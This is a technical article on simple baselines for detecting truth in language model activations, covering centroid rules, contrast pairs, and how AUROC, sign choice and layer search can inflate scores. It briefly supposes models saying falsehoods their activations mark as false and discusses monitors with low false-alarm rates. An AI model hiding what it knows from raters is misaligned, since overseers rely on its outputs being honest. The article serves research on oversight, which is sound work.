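# Simple and unsupervised baselines for reading truth from language model activations

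## The true-or-false task, the centroid rule and where labels enter

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. While it processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which differ on average between true and false sentences. Researchers can therefore often tell from the activations alone whether a simple sentence such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" is true.

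The standard tool for reading truth from activations is a probe, a small classifier trained on the activations of statements that people have labeled true or false. Much simpler rules can also work. One averages the activations of the true statements and of the false statements, then checks which average a new statement is closer to. Others find the direction in which paired statements differ most, sort the activations into groups, or pick a direction at random. These rules matter as baselines because training a probe is worthwhile only where it beats them. Some are also useful in themselves because they need few or no true/false labels, and reliable labels may not exist for the questions people would most like to ask a model.

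### From a statement to a vector

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that repeatedly update a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each token of the input. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It begins as the embedding, the model's starting vector for the token. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. The vector has the same length at every layer, from a few hundred numbers in a small model to tens of thousands in a large one.

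Components called attention heads copy information from one token's stream to another's. In models that generate text from left to right, a token receives information only from itself and the tokens before it. Only the last token can therefore receive information from the whole statement, so most experimenters take their measurements there. They run the statement through the model once, record the residual stream at the last token after every layer, and pick one layer. The vector at that layer is the statement's activation. In Qwen2-7B, one of eleven models that Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) study in *The Confidence Manifold*, each statement yields 28 candidate vectors, one per layer, of 3,584 numbers each.

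Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, read the activation at the punctuation mark that ends the sentence. When they read it at the final word instead, the activations sometimes grouped by that word, so that statements ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, explains why the full stop is preferable. If a true and a false sentence end in the same token, that token's identity cannot separate their activations, so any difference must come from earlier positions.

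Many datasets consist of questions, which an experimenter turns into statements by attaching an answer. TruthfulQA, for example, contains 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, along with correct and incorrect answers. Researchers call a model's activations teacher-forced when it processes answers like these that it did not write. Results on such activations concern whether and where a model encodes correctness. Cho and colleagues stress that these results do not establish how well a detector would work on text the model writes itself.

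### The trained probe

Write x for the activation of a statement and y for its label, 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The usual supervised probe is logistic regression, which assigns the statement a probability of being true:

p(true | x) = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w is a vector of weights, one for each coordinate of the activation. The product w·x multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results, b is a number that shifts the threshold, and σ maps the total to a number between 0 and 1. Training searches for the w and b that minimise the penalty −[y log p + (1−y) log(1−p)], summed over the labelled statements. Cho and colleagues add a second penalty on the size of w, a common precaution. With 3,584 weights and only about a thousand examples, many weight vectors would fit every label, even if the labels were random.

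A linear probe assigns the same probability to any two statements with the same value of w·x, however much they differ otherwise. It therefore amounts to a direction in activation space and a threshold along it. Most of the simple rules also consist of a direction and a threshold, and they differ from the probe in how they find the direction.

### The centroid rule

A class centroid is the mean activation of one class. Let μT be the mean activation of all statements labelled true and μF the mean activation of all statements labelled false. The centroid rule classifies a new statement as true if its activation x is closer to μT than to μF.

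This looks like a rule about distances, but it is also a projection onto a direction. Expanding the squares gives

‖x−μF‖² − ‖x−μT‖² = (‖x‖² − 2x·μF + ‖μF‖²) − (‖x‖² − 2x·μT + ‖μT‖²)

and the two ‖x‖² terms cancel, which leaves

‖x−μF‖² − ‖x−μT‖² = 2x·(μT−μF) + (‖μF‖² − ‖μT‖²).

The last bracket is the same for every statement, so whether x lies nearer the true centroid depends only on x·(μT−μF), its position along the vector from the false centroid to the true one. Researchers call this vector the difference of means. The centroid rule has the same form as logistic regression, with μT−μF in place of w.

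Suppose activations had only two coordinates, with true statements at (2,1) and (4,3) and false statements at (0,1) and (2,−1). The true centroid is (3,2) and the false centroid is (1,0). A new statement at (3,1) is at squared distance 1 from the true centroid and 5 from the false one, so the rule classifies it as true. The difference of means gives the same result. That difference is (2,2), and its dot product with (3,1) is 8. The constant is the squared length of the false centroid minus that of the true centroid, which is 1 − 13 = −12. Doubling the dot product and adding the constant gives 16 − 12 = 4, which equals the difference between the squared distances, 5 − 1.

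In this example, the true point (2,1) is exactly halfway between the centroids, at squared distance 2 from each, so the centroid rule ties on one of the four statements used to compute the centroids. A trained probe would avoid the tie. Marks and Tegmark point out that when a straight line can separate the classes, logistic regression approaches the line with the widest margin on either side. Here that line consists of the points whose coordinates sum to 2, while on the centroid boundary they sum to 3. The two rules share a direction and differ only in threshold, so both would get a perfect score on a measure that depends only on ranking, such as AUROC (the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one).

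Marks and Tegmark use the difference of means, θ = μT−μF, to build what they call a mass-mean probe, p(x) = σ(θ·x). They first subtract the overall mean from the data, and they use no bias term b. If the dataset has equal numbers of true and false statements, the overall mean is the midpoint between the centroids, so the probe makes the same decisions as the centroid rule. For new statements of the same kind as those used to build the probe, they offer a corrected version, σ(θ·Σ⁻¹x), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations within each class. This matrix measures how much the coordinates vary, individually and together, around the class means. The correction gives less weight to directions in which statements vary greatly for reasons other than truth. The corrected probe amounts to linear discriminant analysis, a statistical method from the 1930s.

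They also prove that if both classes follow bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions with the same Σ, logistic regression with unlimited data finds the direction Σ⁻¹θ. The plain centroid rule therefore finds the same direction as the trained probe when the variation within each class is equally large in every direction. This condition holds for the four points above, where Σ is the identity matrix. Real activations are less uniform, and a few coordinates may take much larger values than the rest. These few can dominate a distance because it weights all coordinates equally, so experimenters often rescale each coordinate before measuring distances.

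Cho and colleagues use a version of the rule that gives a score between 0 and 1. If dT and dF are the unsquared distances to the true and false centroids, the score is e^(−dT) / (e^(−dT) + e^(−dF)), or about 0.77 for the new point in the example. The score is above one half exactly when the point is closer to the true centroid, so it leads to the same decisions as the projection. It can rank statements slightly differently, because the cancellation that makes the rule linear works only for squared distances.

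The centroid rule is training-free because it needs no optimiser, only two averages, each computed in a single pass over the data. But it is supervised, because true/false labels determine which activations go into which average. Discussions of baselines often group it with unsupervised methods, presumably because nothing in it looks like learning. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) classes it more accurately, comparing the mass-mean probe with logistic regression, a support vector machine and a small neural network, all of which learn from labelled statements. Cho and colleagues call their main variant "supervised by construction" because it projects the activations onto directions that vary together with the labels before computing the centroids. Without the projection, the method uses the labels once instead of twice.

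### The same rule without labels

Like the centroid rule, k-means with k set to two assigns each activation to the nearer of two centroids, but it finds the centroids without any labels. It starts from two provisional centroids, assigns every activation to the nearer one, replaces each centroid with the average of the activations assigned to it, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. The algorithm aims to minimize the total squared distance between the activations and their assigned centroids.

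That aim does not involve truth. In the four-point example, splitting the points into true and false gives a total of 8. Putting (4,3) in its own group and the other three points together gives 5⅓, the lowest total of any split. The new statement at (3,1) then joins the larger group, which contains both false statements. In a real model, the groups may well follow topic, sentence length or wording if these move the activations further than truth does. Even when the two groups match true and false, the algorithm does not identify which is which.

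### Why anyone would do without labels

Labels are easy to get for questions about the world's capital cities, so there is little reason to discard them. Label-free methods are more useful for questions whose answers people cannot reliably check. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) motivates them by describing how ordinary training can push a model away from the truth. A model that imitates human text may reproduce human errors, and a model trained to produce text that people rate highly may produce errors that the raters cannot detect. As models take on harder subjects, people become less able to check them.

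A supervised probe has the same weakness. If the people who supply the labels share a misconception, the direction that best fits their labels will follow what they believe rather than what is true. If nobody can answer the questions, there are no labels to fit. A method that finds the direction without labels would avoid both problems, if it does find truth. Experimenters can check that only on questions they can already answer, so the case for using the method on questions nobody can answer rests on extrapolation. Where good labels exist, Burns and colleagues treat logistic regression as an upper bound on their own method's performance.

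Instead of labels, Burns and colleagues use the fact that a clear yes-no question cannot have both answers. They attach "Yes" to one copy of each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and "No" to another. The result is a contrast pair, two versions of one statement or answer of which exactly one is true. The two halves of every pair should fall on opposite sides of whatever direction represents truth. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), trains a probe to satisfy this requirement.

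The two halves of such a pair also differ in their last word, which is "Yes" in one and "No" in the other. To remove this shared difference in wording, Burns and colleagues average the activations of all the "Yes" versions and subtract the result from each of them, then do the same for the "No" versions. This step resembles computing class centroids, but it needs no truth labels because it groups statements by their last word, and each group contains both true and false statements. The strongest remaining difference may still not be truth, a gap in the original argument that *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) addresses.

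### Five places where labels enter

Calling a method "unsupervised" is not very informative by itself, because a rule for reading truth has several steps and can use labels at any of them. Vicidomini distinguishes four steps, namely dataset construction, direction estimation, orientation and evaluation. Choosing the layer is a fifth.

Labels can enter when the dataset is built, depending on the kind of contrast pair. Anyone can attach "Yes" and "No" to a question without knowing the answer. Vicidomini instead pairs statements such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet.", and the writer must know which word makes the sentence true. A method that starts from these pairs is not unsupervised at this step, even if its later steps are, as Vicidomini acknowledges. In practice, building question-and-answer pairs tends to involve some labels too. Burns and colleagues took their questions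 from existing benchmarks and balanced them so that each answer was correct equally often.

To find the direction, logistic regression and the centroid rule require the truth value of every statement, while a contrast-pair method requires only that the two halves of each pair differ in truth value. An experimenter can take the difference between the halves of each pair and find the line along which these differences spread out most. Swapping the halves of a pair reverses the sign of its difference but leaves the line unchanged, so the experimenter doesn't need to know which half is true.

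Either end of a line could mean true, so the sign must also be chosen. The sign is a single bit, but if it is wrong, a rule that would be right 90 per cent of the time is wrong 90 per cent of the time. Label-free methods cannot determine the sign from the symmetry of a pair alone. Vicidomini chooses it using the labels of the training statements. In their evaluations, Burns and colleagues score both signs on the test set and keep the better result, although they also describe a way to identify the "true" end without labels, using statements joined by "and".

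Accuracy varies with depth and peaked in the middle layers in every model and dataset that *How Context Shapes Truth* tested, so picking the best of 28 layers affects the result. Labels usually guide this choice, which is easy to overlook. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) takes the layer at which true and false activations lie furthest apart relative to the spread within each class, a measure that requires labels. Vicidomini takes the layer with the best score on training data. Burns and colleagues choose without labels, using the last layer by default. For models with two separate stacks of layers, they choose the stack on which their unsupervised objective reaches the lower value.

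Scoring a method to show that it works always requires labels, even if the method uses none elsewhere. Accuracy measures agreement with the right answers, and AUROC compares the scores of true statements with those of false ones.

| Family of rules | Building the dataset | Finding the direction | Choosing the sign | Choosing the layer | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained probe | Labels | Labels, through training | Comes with the direction | Usually labels | Labels |
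| Centroid rule | Labels | Labels, through averaging | Comes with the direction | Usually labels | Labels |
| Contrast-pair methods | None if both answers are attached mechanically; labels if an author writes the false version | Only the pairing | Usually labels, one bit | Labels, or a label-free criterion | Labels |
| Clustering and label-free scores | None | None | Labels, one bit | Labels, or fixed in advance | Labels |
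| Random direction | None | None | Labels, one bit | Labels, or fixed in advance | Labels |

The fourth row groups two-cluster k-means with scores that involve no direction, such as the length of the activation vector or a measure of how isolated the vector is among its neighbours. Cho and colleagues test one such score, the distance to the nearest k-means centroid, under the name "cluster uncertainty". It resembles the centroid rule, but it measures how far a statement lies from the nearest cluster rather than which cluster the statement belongs to. The last row is a random direction, whose weights are drawn without looking at any data, and it serves as a baseline that every other rule should beat.

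### True, and represented as true

All these labels record facts about the world, but the activations depend on what the model has learned, which may not match those facts. If a model never learned what a minor historical figure's mother tongue was, its activations may contain nothing that lets any rule separate true statements about it from false ones. A low score then reflects a gap in the model's knowledge rather than a fault in the rule.

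Vicidomini measures this with the know-rate, the share of facts that a model reproduces correctly when it completes a sentence with its most probable tokens. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, reproduced 64 of 200 facts from CounterFact, a collection of factual claims. This is a lower bound, because a model may contain a fact but continue the sentence another way within the eight tokens allowed.

A model's output can also differ from the truth value its activations encode. A model may write that Sydney is the capital of Australia because the error is common in its training text, while its activations still mark the sentence as false. Such cases make this research attractive. Burns and colleagues aim to find what models know as distinct from what they say, and Marks and Tegmark want to determine whether a model "believes" a statement. A probe can't establish belief, because a high score shows that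 a rule can read the truth value from the activations but doesn't show whether the model uses it.

A high score also doesn't prove that the rule reads truth rather than something that usually accompanies it. Marks and Tegmark use only simple, uncontroversial statements, and they concede that such statements cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed" or "verifiable". They can rule out one alternative, that the activations merely reflect how probable a text is. LLaMA-2-70B, the largest model they study, assigns "France" the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in", even though it makes the sentence false.

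## How separation is scored and what inflates the score

Every rule in this comparison gives each statement a number, and higher numbers are supposed to indicate truth. Researchers use either accuracy or AUROC to measure how well the numbers separate true statements from false ones. The way the experimenter runs the test can inflate both measures. A few extra points matter little for a probe that scores 0.95, but they can make a useless baseline appear to work.

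### Accuracy and AUROC

Accuracy is the share of statements that a rule classifies correctly, and it depends on the threshold above which the rule labels a statement true. Suppose three true statements score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three false ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. With the threshold at 0.5, the rule gets four of the six right. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 means the rule also classifies the true statement at 0.4 correctly, which raises accuracy to five out of six even though the scores haven't changed.

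AUROC needs no threshold. It is the fraction of true-false pairs in which the true statement scores higher, with a tie counting as half. The example has nine pairs. The true statement at 0.9 scores higher than all three false ones, and those at 0.6 and 0.4 each score higher than every false one except the one at 0.7. That makes seven of nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.78. If the true statement at 0.4 scored 0.3 instead, it would tie with a false one, and the AUROC would be 6.5/9, or 0.72.

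The abbreviation stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For every possible threshold, the curve plots the share of one class that a rule correctly flags against the share of the other class that it flags by mistake. The area under the curve equals the fraction of pairs, with one example from each class, that are ordered correctly.

An AUROC is easier to picture as a distance. Suppose the scores of both classes follow bell curves with the same standard deviation σ, and the two means lie d standard deviations apart. Draw one true and one false statement at random and subtract the false score from the true one. The difference also follows a bell curve, with mean dσ and standard deviation σ√2, because the variances of independent quantities add. The pair is in the right order when the difference is positive, which gives

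AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. An AUROC of 0.72 corresponds to a gap of about 0.8 standard deviations, and 0.91 to a gap of about 1.9. These are the lowest and highest scores that Cho and colleagues report for the centroid rule when they rescale each coordinate but leave out the projection. With the best possible threshold, halfway between the means, a rule with the smaller gap would classify 66 per cent of a balanced set correctly, and one with the larger gap 83 per cent.

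The formula also shows that the same gain in AUROC requires a larger increase in separation when AUROC is already high. Raising AUROC from 0.96 to 0.98 takes about six times as much extra distance between the means as raising it from 0.60 to 0.62.

### Scores below one half

A rule that orders statements at random has an AUROC of 0.5 on average, but on a small test set its score will often be a little higher or lower. With 45 true and 45 false statements, all independent, the standard deviation is about 0.06, so a score of 0.45 is consistent with random ordering.

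An AUROC far below 0.5 means that false statements usually score higher than true ones, so the rule separates the classes but with the wrong sign. Reversing the sign turns an AUROC of A into 1 − A. A direction that Vicidomini fitted on affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on other affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. Reversing it would raise the AUROC on negated statements to 0.921 but lower it to 0.019 on affirmative ones, so neither sign works for both.

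Probes that Cho and colleagues trained on TruthfulQA scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on HaluEval, a collection of correct and fabricated answers. Probes trained on HaluEval scored about 0.98 or higher, so the activations did separate the two kinds of answer. Cho and colleagues attribute the low scores to a direction that "is present but pointed elsewhere", and report that the HaluEval and TruthfulQA directions are almost at right angles. The angle alone would not explain a score of 0.18, since an unrelated direction could as easily score above 0.5 as below it. The TruthfulQA direction must also respond to something more common in HaluEval's wrong answers than in its correct ones.

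### Choosing the sign on the test set

Someone who flips a coin to judge each of 400 statements gets 50 per cent right on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points. If they can reverse all their guesses after seeing that they scored below 50 per cent, a score of 48 per cent becomes 52, and the average rises to about 52 per cent. The gain is the average distance of the original score from 50 per cent, which is 2.5 × √(2/π), or about 2.0 points. With only 100 statements, the gain is about 4 points.

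The remedy is to choose the sign with labels from the training statements, as Vicidomini does. This takes very few labels if the rule is good. When a rule is right 90 per cent of the time, a majority vote over five labelled statements picks the wrong sign less than 1 per cent of the time, but this rises to about 32 per cent when the rule is right only 60 per cent of the time. The rules whose scores gain most from choosing the sign on the test set are therefore also the hardest to assign the correct sign using training labels.

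Besides sampling noise, another problem is that a rule that ignores the labels may respond to a real difference between the classes, but with an arbitrary sign. For example, *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) studies harmful intent in users' requests, rather than the truth of statements, in 12 models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. For methods that do not learn a sign from labels, it reports an "effective AUROC", the larger of A and 1 − A on the evaluation set.

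Under this convention, one random direction per model scored between 0.54 and 0.74, with an average of 0.64. The evaluation set contained 670 harmful and 750 harmless prompts, so noise alone would give only about 0.51. The rest must come from real differences between the two sets of prompts that the random directions happened to pick up. Choosing the sign on separate labelled data would barely change these numbers. A label-free rule should therefore be compared with a random direction whose sign is chosen the same way, rather than with 0.5.

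Reporting the larger of A and 1 − A can also hide a failure to transfer. The TruthfulQA probe's score of 0.18 on HaluEval would become 0.82, although anyone applying the probe there without labels would have no reason to reverse its predictions.

Choosing the sign on the test data does little harm when it favours the method being argued against. Cho and colleagues used the full dataset to choose the sign of a label-free score from earlier work, and acknowledge that this favours the score. Even with this advantage it reached only 0.51 to 0.58, which makes their negative result more convincing.

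### Related statements in training and test

A rule should be scored on statements that were not used to fit it. To make the most of a small dataset, researchers use cross-validation. They divide the statements into, say, five parts called folds, fit the rule on four, score it on the fifth, and repeat until each fold has been the test set once.

Random folds can inflate a probe's score when several statements come from the same question. If two wordings of the same correct answer land in different folds, a probe with thousands of weights can memorise one and classify the other correctly without learning anything about truth in general.

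A careless split between training and test sets can also lower the score. If "The Sun is a star" is in the training set with the label true, and "The Sun is a planet" is in the test set, a probe that has learned to associate the Sun with "true" will wrongly label the second statement true. Scores from a careless split are therefore hard to interpret even when they are not inflated.

Grouped cross-validation prevents both errors by keeping related statements in the same fold. Cho and colleagues group by question, and Vicidomini keeps the two halves of each pair together. Any step that prepares the activations also has to be fitted on the training folds only, as Cho and colleagues do when they rescale the coordinates and compute their label-guided projection. If they computed the projection on the whole dataset, the test labels would influence the space in which they score the rule.

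In one check, they trained on the original answers to some questions and tested on reworded answers to others. The AUROC was 0.998 on the training answers and 0.926 on the test answers, which gives an idea of how much testing a model on its training statements can raise the score. The centroid rule can memorise less, at least without the projection, because each of 400 statements in a class moves the class average by only 1/400 of its distance from the average of the others.

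Grouping cannot remove a shortcut that is present throughout the dataset. In Llorente-Saguer's data, the harmful prompts from one source all ended in a full stop and the harmless ones usually did not, so punctuation alone gave an AUROC above 0.99 before it was removed.

### Choosing the best layer

Qwen2.5-1.5B has 29 places to read an activation: the starting embedding and the output of each of its 28 layers. If an experimenter scores a useless rule at all 29 and reports only the best result, that result will probably be above 0.5. Vicidomini measures how far above 0.5 with a permutation test, which repeats the experiment with labels that carry no information.

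The test works as follows. First run the whole procedure with the correct labels and record the highest held-out AUROC over all layers, A_obs. Then go through the pairs and, for each one, swap the labels "true" and "false" with probability one half. Rerun the same procedure with these labels, including the search over layers, and record the new maximum, A_b. Do this B times. The p-value, which estimates how often meaningless labels would produce a result at least as high, is

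p = (1 + number of runs with A_b ≥ A_obs) / (B + 1)

Adding one to both the numerator and the denominator counts the real labelling as one of the possible labellings, so the p-value can never be zero. Swapping labels within pairs, instead of shuffling all of them, keeps exactly one true statement in every pair and leaves the topics and wording unchanged.

Vicidomini's direction, which comes from the differences between paired statements, scored 0.938 on 45 pairs of well-known facts. In 200 runs with swapped labels, the best layer averaged 0.588, and 5 per cent of runs exceeded 0.664. None reached 0.938, which gives p = 1/201, or about 0.005. If the 29 layers' scores were independent with a standard deviation of 0.06, the best would average about 0.62. The observed average of 0.588 is lower, as expected, because neighbouring layers have similar activations and tend to score alike.

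These numbers apply to one dataset and one procedure. On a mixture of 250 pairs from two other datasets, the same method scored 0.638, which is lower than the 0.664 that swapped labels sometimes produced on the 45 pairs. Its p-value was still 0.005, because no run with swapped labels on the larger dataset scored as high. Using more statements reduces noise, so searching over layers inflates the score less. The p-value is not a measure of quality, since scores of 0.938 and 0.638 had the same one.

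The test shows that the result is better than a lucky layer, but the 0.938 may still be slightly too high because it is a maximum over held-out scores. Subtracting 0.588 from other scores would not correct them. A cleaner estimate requires choosing the layer on data not used for the final score. Llorente-Saguer fits the direction on 200 prompts, chooses the layer on another 100, and evaluates on the rest.

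When there is too little labelled data for three sets, nested cross-validation can be used instead. It chooses the layer by running an inner round of cross-validation within each training set. Cho and colleagues choose the layer and the number of projected dimensions by the average score on held-out folds, and use nested cross-validation to check whether this choice biases the score. The ordinary score was 0.005 higher than the nested one for Qwen2-7B and 0.026 lower for GPT-2-Large, so they conclude that their selection does not inflate the results.

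They describe the check as covering the choice of both the layer and the number of dimensions, but the search they list covers only the number of dimensions, and the ordinary score in the comparison uses a fixed eight dimensions instead of a selected number. The check therefore does not measure the effect of choosing the layer. That effect is probably small with hundreds of statements and scores around 0.9, but it could account for most of the apparent signal in a baseline near 0.55.

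Plotting the score at every layer is an easy additional safeguard, because an isolated peak in a noisy curve deserves more suspicion than a score that stays high across neighbouring layers. In three of the four model families that Llorente-Saguer tested, the difference of means and a direction optimised from it both scored above 0.92 from the early layers onward, so picking a slightly different layer would change little for either.

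### Balanced classes

Datasets of paired statements contain equal numbers of true and false statements, so an experimenter without labels can set the threshold at the median score and know that half the statements belong on each side. The mass-mean probe benefits in a similar way because it centres the data on their overall mean.

Outside the laboratory, the proportions of true and false statements are unknown. If the rule with an AUROC of 0.91 is applied to 1,000 statements, 50 of them false, a threshold halfway between the class means correctly flags about 41 of the false statements and wrongly flags about 160 of the true ones. Only about one flag in five is correct. The rule's accuracy is 83 per cent, but calling every statement true would give 95 per cent.

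Centring the scores on these new statements makes this worse. Because 95 per cent of the statements are true, the mean score of the whole set is only about a tenth of a standard deviation from the mean score of the true ones. A threshold at that overall mean would flag about 440 of the 950 true statements as false.

AUROC is the same in all these cases because it doesn't depend on the proportion of true statements or the threshold. That makes it a good measure of separation, but it doesn't show whether a usable threshold can be found. Fixing the threshold on labelled training data and then reporting accuracy on test sets with other proportions of true statements solves this problem.

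Contrast pairs can make the task even easier. Someone who knows that exactly one of two statements is true can pick the one with the higher score, without needing a threshold. If the two scores are independent, the probability of picking correctly equals the AUROC, which is 91 per cent in the example, compared with 83 per cent accuracy when statements are judged one by one. A comparison between methods should therefore use either accuracy on pairs or accuracy on single statements throughout.

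### Catching cases with few false alarms

A monitor that reads everything a model writes has to keep false alarms rare. Its designers might set the threshold so that only 1 per cent of true statements trigger an alarm, then measure the share of false statements it catches. This share is the true-positive rate at a 1 per cent false-positive rate, where a "positive" is a false statement, which the monitor should flag.

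If the scores of both classes are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, a threshold that flags 1% of harmless cases lies 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless mean. The monitor then catches a fraction Φ(d − 2.33) of the cases it should flag, where d is the distance between the two class means in standard deviations and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

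| AUROC | Gap between means, in standard deviations | Share caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 1% |
| 0.72 | 0.8 | 7% |
| 0.91 | 1.9 | 33% |
| 0.96 | 2.5 | 56% |
| 0.98 | 2.9 | 72% |

AUROC can be high even when the share caught at a low false-alarm rate is small, because AUROC averages over all false-alarm rates, most of which no one would tolerate. Rates below 1 per cent make up only one hundredth of the curve's width, so a rule could catch nothing in that region and still have an AUROC of 0.99.

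Llorente-Saguer's results on harmful intent show that methods with similar AUROCs can differ widely in how much they detect at a low false-alarm rate, though the results cannot establish how truth probes would fare. The study compares three ways of finding a direction from 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. Their average AUROCs were 0.982, 0.975 and 0.962, but at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate they caught 80, 71 and 61 per cent of harmful prompts. The second method, the difference of means, was only 0.007 below the best in AUROC but caught 9 percentage points fewer harmful prompts.

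ShieldGemma, a safety classifier with 9 billion parameters, had an AUROC of 0.939 on the same prompts but caught only 30 per cent of the harmful ones. The bell-curve formula would predict about 44 per cent. The likely reason is that a third of the harmless prompts were chosen to resemble harmful ones. These can raise the highest harmless scores, which determine where a strict threshold is set, while hardly affecting the AUROC.

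The same measure shows that a direction can transfer poorly between models even when AUROC drops only slightly. Llorente-Saguer took a direction fitted on the base version of Gemma-3, before its developers trained it to follow instructions, and applied it to the instruction-tuned version. AUROC was 0.922, compared with 0.979 for the tuned model's own direction, but the transferred direction caught 18 per cent of harmful prompts instead of 75.

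The measure is imprecise because it depends on a handful of cases. With 750 harmless prompts, the seven or eight that score highest set the threshold. For the difference of means on one small Qwen model, the 95 per cent confidence interval was 50 to 76 per cent for the share caught, but only 0.966 to 0.980 for AUROC. Truth datasets are often smaller. One per cent of the true statements in Vicidomini's 45 pairs is less than one statement, and even in TruthfulQA, with one correct answer for each of its 817 questions, one per cent is about eight answers.

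## Two class centroids on raw activations, from GPT-2 to 7-billion-parameter models

In a February 2026 preprint, Cho and colleagues tested the centroid rule on nine language models, from GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, to two models with about 7 billion. On held-out answers, the rule's AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.91, and a trained probe scored 0.01 to 0.07 higher. The preprint's tables do not all follow the same procedure, so small differences between them mean little.

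The data are TruthfulQA's 817 questions, each paired with a correct and an incorrect answer. The final layer gave the best score in the GPT-2 family, while in the larger models the best layer was roughly half to three quarters of the way up. The choice of layer greatly affects the score. In one sweep, the AUROC rose from 0.52 at the lowest layer to 0.92 at layer 23.

The three GPT-2 models are base models, trained only to continue text, and the other six are instruction-tuned. In the table below, "raw centroid" means the centroid rule applied to the full activation, with each coordinate rescaled. "Projected centroid" means the same rule applied after projecting the activation onto eight directions chosen using the labels.

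| Model | Raw centroid | Projected centroid | Trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.719 | 0.777 | 0.754 |
| GPT-2-Medium | 0.736 | 0.794 | 0.770 |
| GPT-2-Large | 0.746 | 0.785 | 0.755 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.808 | 0.889 | 0.859 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.833 | 0.902 | 0.888 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.842 | 0.913 | 0.916 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.864 | 0.912 | 0.908 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.871 | 0.924 | 0.912 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.910 | 0.944 | 0.943 |

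The choice of model affects the score more than the choice of method. Moving from GPT-2 to Llama-3.2-3B adds 0.19 to the raw centroid's score, while replacing the raw centroid with a trained probe adds 0.04 on average. The smaller gain still matters. The difference between methods is largest for Qwen2-7B, where the raw centroid scores 0.842 and the trained probe 0.916. By the bell-curve formula, those scores correspond to gaps of 1.4 and 1.95 standard deviations between true and false answers.

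The size of the probe's lead also depends on which of its scores is used. For Qwen2-7B on TruthfulQA, Cho and colleagues report probe scores of 0.916 in this comparison, 0.94 in a comparison with methods that read the model's output, and 0.885 in a comparison of classifiers after projection. Against 0.94, the raw centroid would trail by 0.10 instead of 0.07. They don't say whether the probe in the table above used the full activations or the projected ones.

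Answer length does not explain the results. A probe using only answer length scored 0.54, and matching the lengths of correct and incorrect answers lowered the main scores by 1.3 per cent.

### Rescaling each coordinate

Before computing the centroids, Cho and colleagues standardise each coordinate of the activations by subtracting its mean over the training answers and dividing by its standard deviation. This step uses no labels. Without it, GPT-2's score falls from 0.719 to 0.469, slightly worse than chance. They attribute the fall to a few coordinates with very large values.

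For example, suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first averages 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The second is unrelated to truth and has a standard deviation of 100. With 400 training statements per class, the two class averages of the second coordinate typically differ by several units by chance. Suppose the centroids are (1, 3.5) and (−1, −3.5).

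A true statement at (1, −40) has exactly the first coordinate expected of a true statement. Its squared distance is 0 + 43.5² ≈ 1,892 from the true centroid and 2² + 36.5² ≈ 1,336 from the false one, so the rule labels it false. The second coordinate determines this result, even though its class averages differ only by chance. Over many statements, the rule's AUROC would be about 0.50.

Standardising divides the first coordinate by about 1.4 and the second by about 100. The statement moves to (0.71, −0.40) and the centroids to (0.71, 0.035) and (−0.71, −0.035). The squared distances become 0.19 and 2.13, so the rule classifies the statement correctly, and its AUROC rises to 0.92.

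In the original units, standardising changes the direction that the rule uses. If s_j is the standard deviation of coordinate j and θ_j is the difference between the class means there, the score is

Σ_j θ_j x_j / s_j²

up to a constant. The corrected mass-mean probe divides by the full covariance matrix, whereas this rule divides each coordinate by its own variance and ignores how coordinates vary together. (It also uses the variance over all statements, while the mass-mean correction uses the variance within each class.) The "raw" centroid rule in the table is therefore already a step away from the plain difference of means.

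Rescaling made little difference for four of the five models that Cho and colleagues also tested without it. The scores of GPT-2-Large, Mistral-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.2-3B fell by only 0.006 to 0.017 without rescaling, but GPT-2's score collapsed. Someone who tested only GPT-2, without rescaling, would have wrongly concluded that its class means contain no information about truth.

### What the supervised projection adds

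The projection comes from partial least squares (PLS), a regression method that looks for directions along which the data vary together with the quantity to be predicted. *Partial least squares for discrimination* points out that statisticians did not originally design PLS for classification. To use it for that purpose, one codes the labels as 0 and 1 and treats them as ordinary numbers. The first direction is the unit vector for which the projected data have the highest covariance with the label, as *Binary disease prediction using tail quantiles of the distribution of continuous biomarkers* (2021) describes.

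With binary labels, this direction has a simple form. Let x_i be the standardised activation of statement i, y_i its label, n the number of statements and p the share of them that are true. For a unit vector a,

cov(a·x, y) = (1/n) Σ_i (y_i − p)(a·x_i) = a·c, where c = (1/n) Σ_i (y_i − p) x_i

Each of the pn true statements enters c with weight 1 − p, and each of the (1 − p)n false ones with weight −p. Summing the two groups gives

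c = p(1 − p)μT − (1 − p)p μF = p(1 − p)(μT − μF)

The dot product of a unit vector with a fixed vector c is largest when the two point the same way, so the first PLS direction is the difference of means, scaled to length one. Class balance affects the length of c but not its direction.

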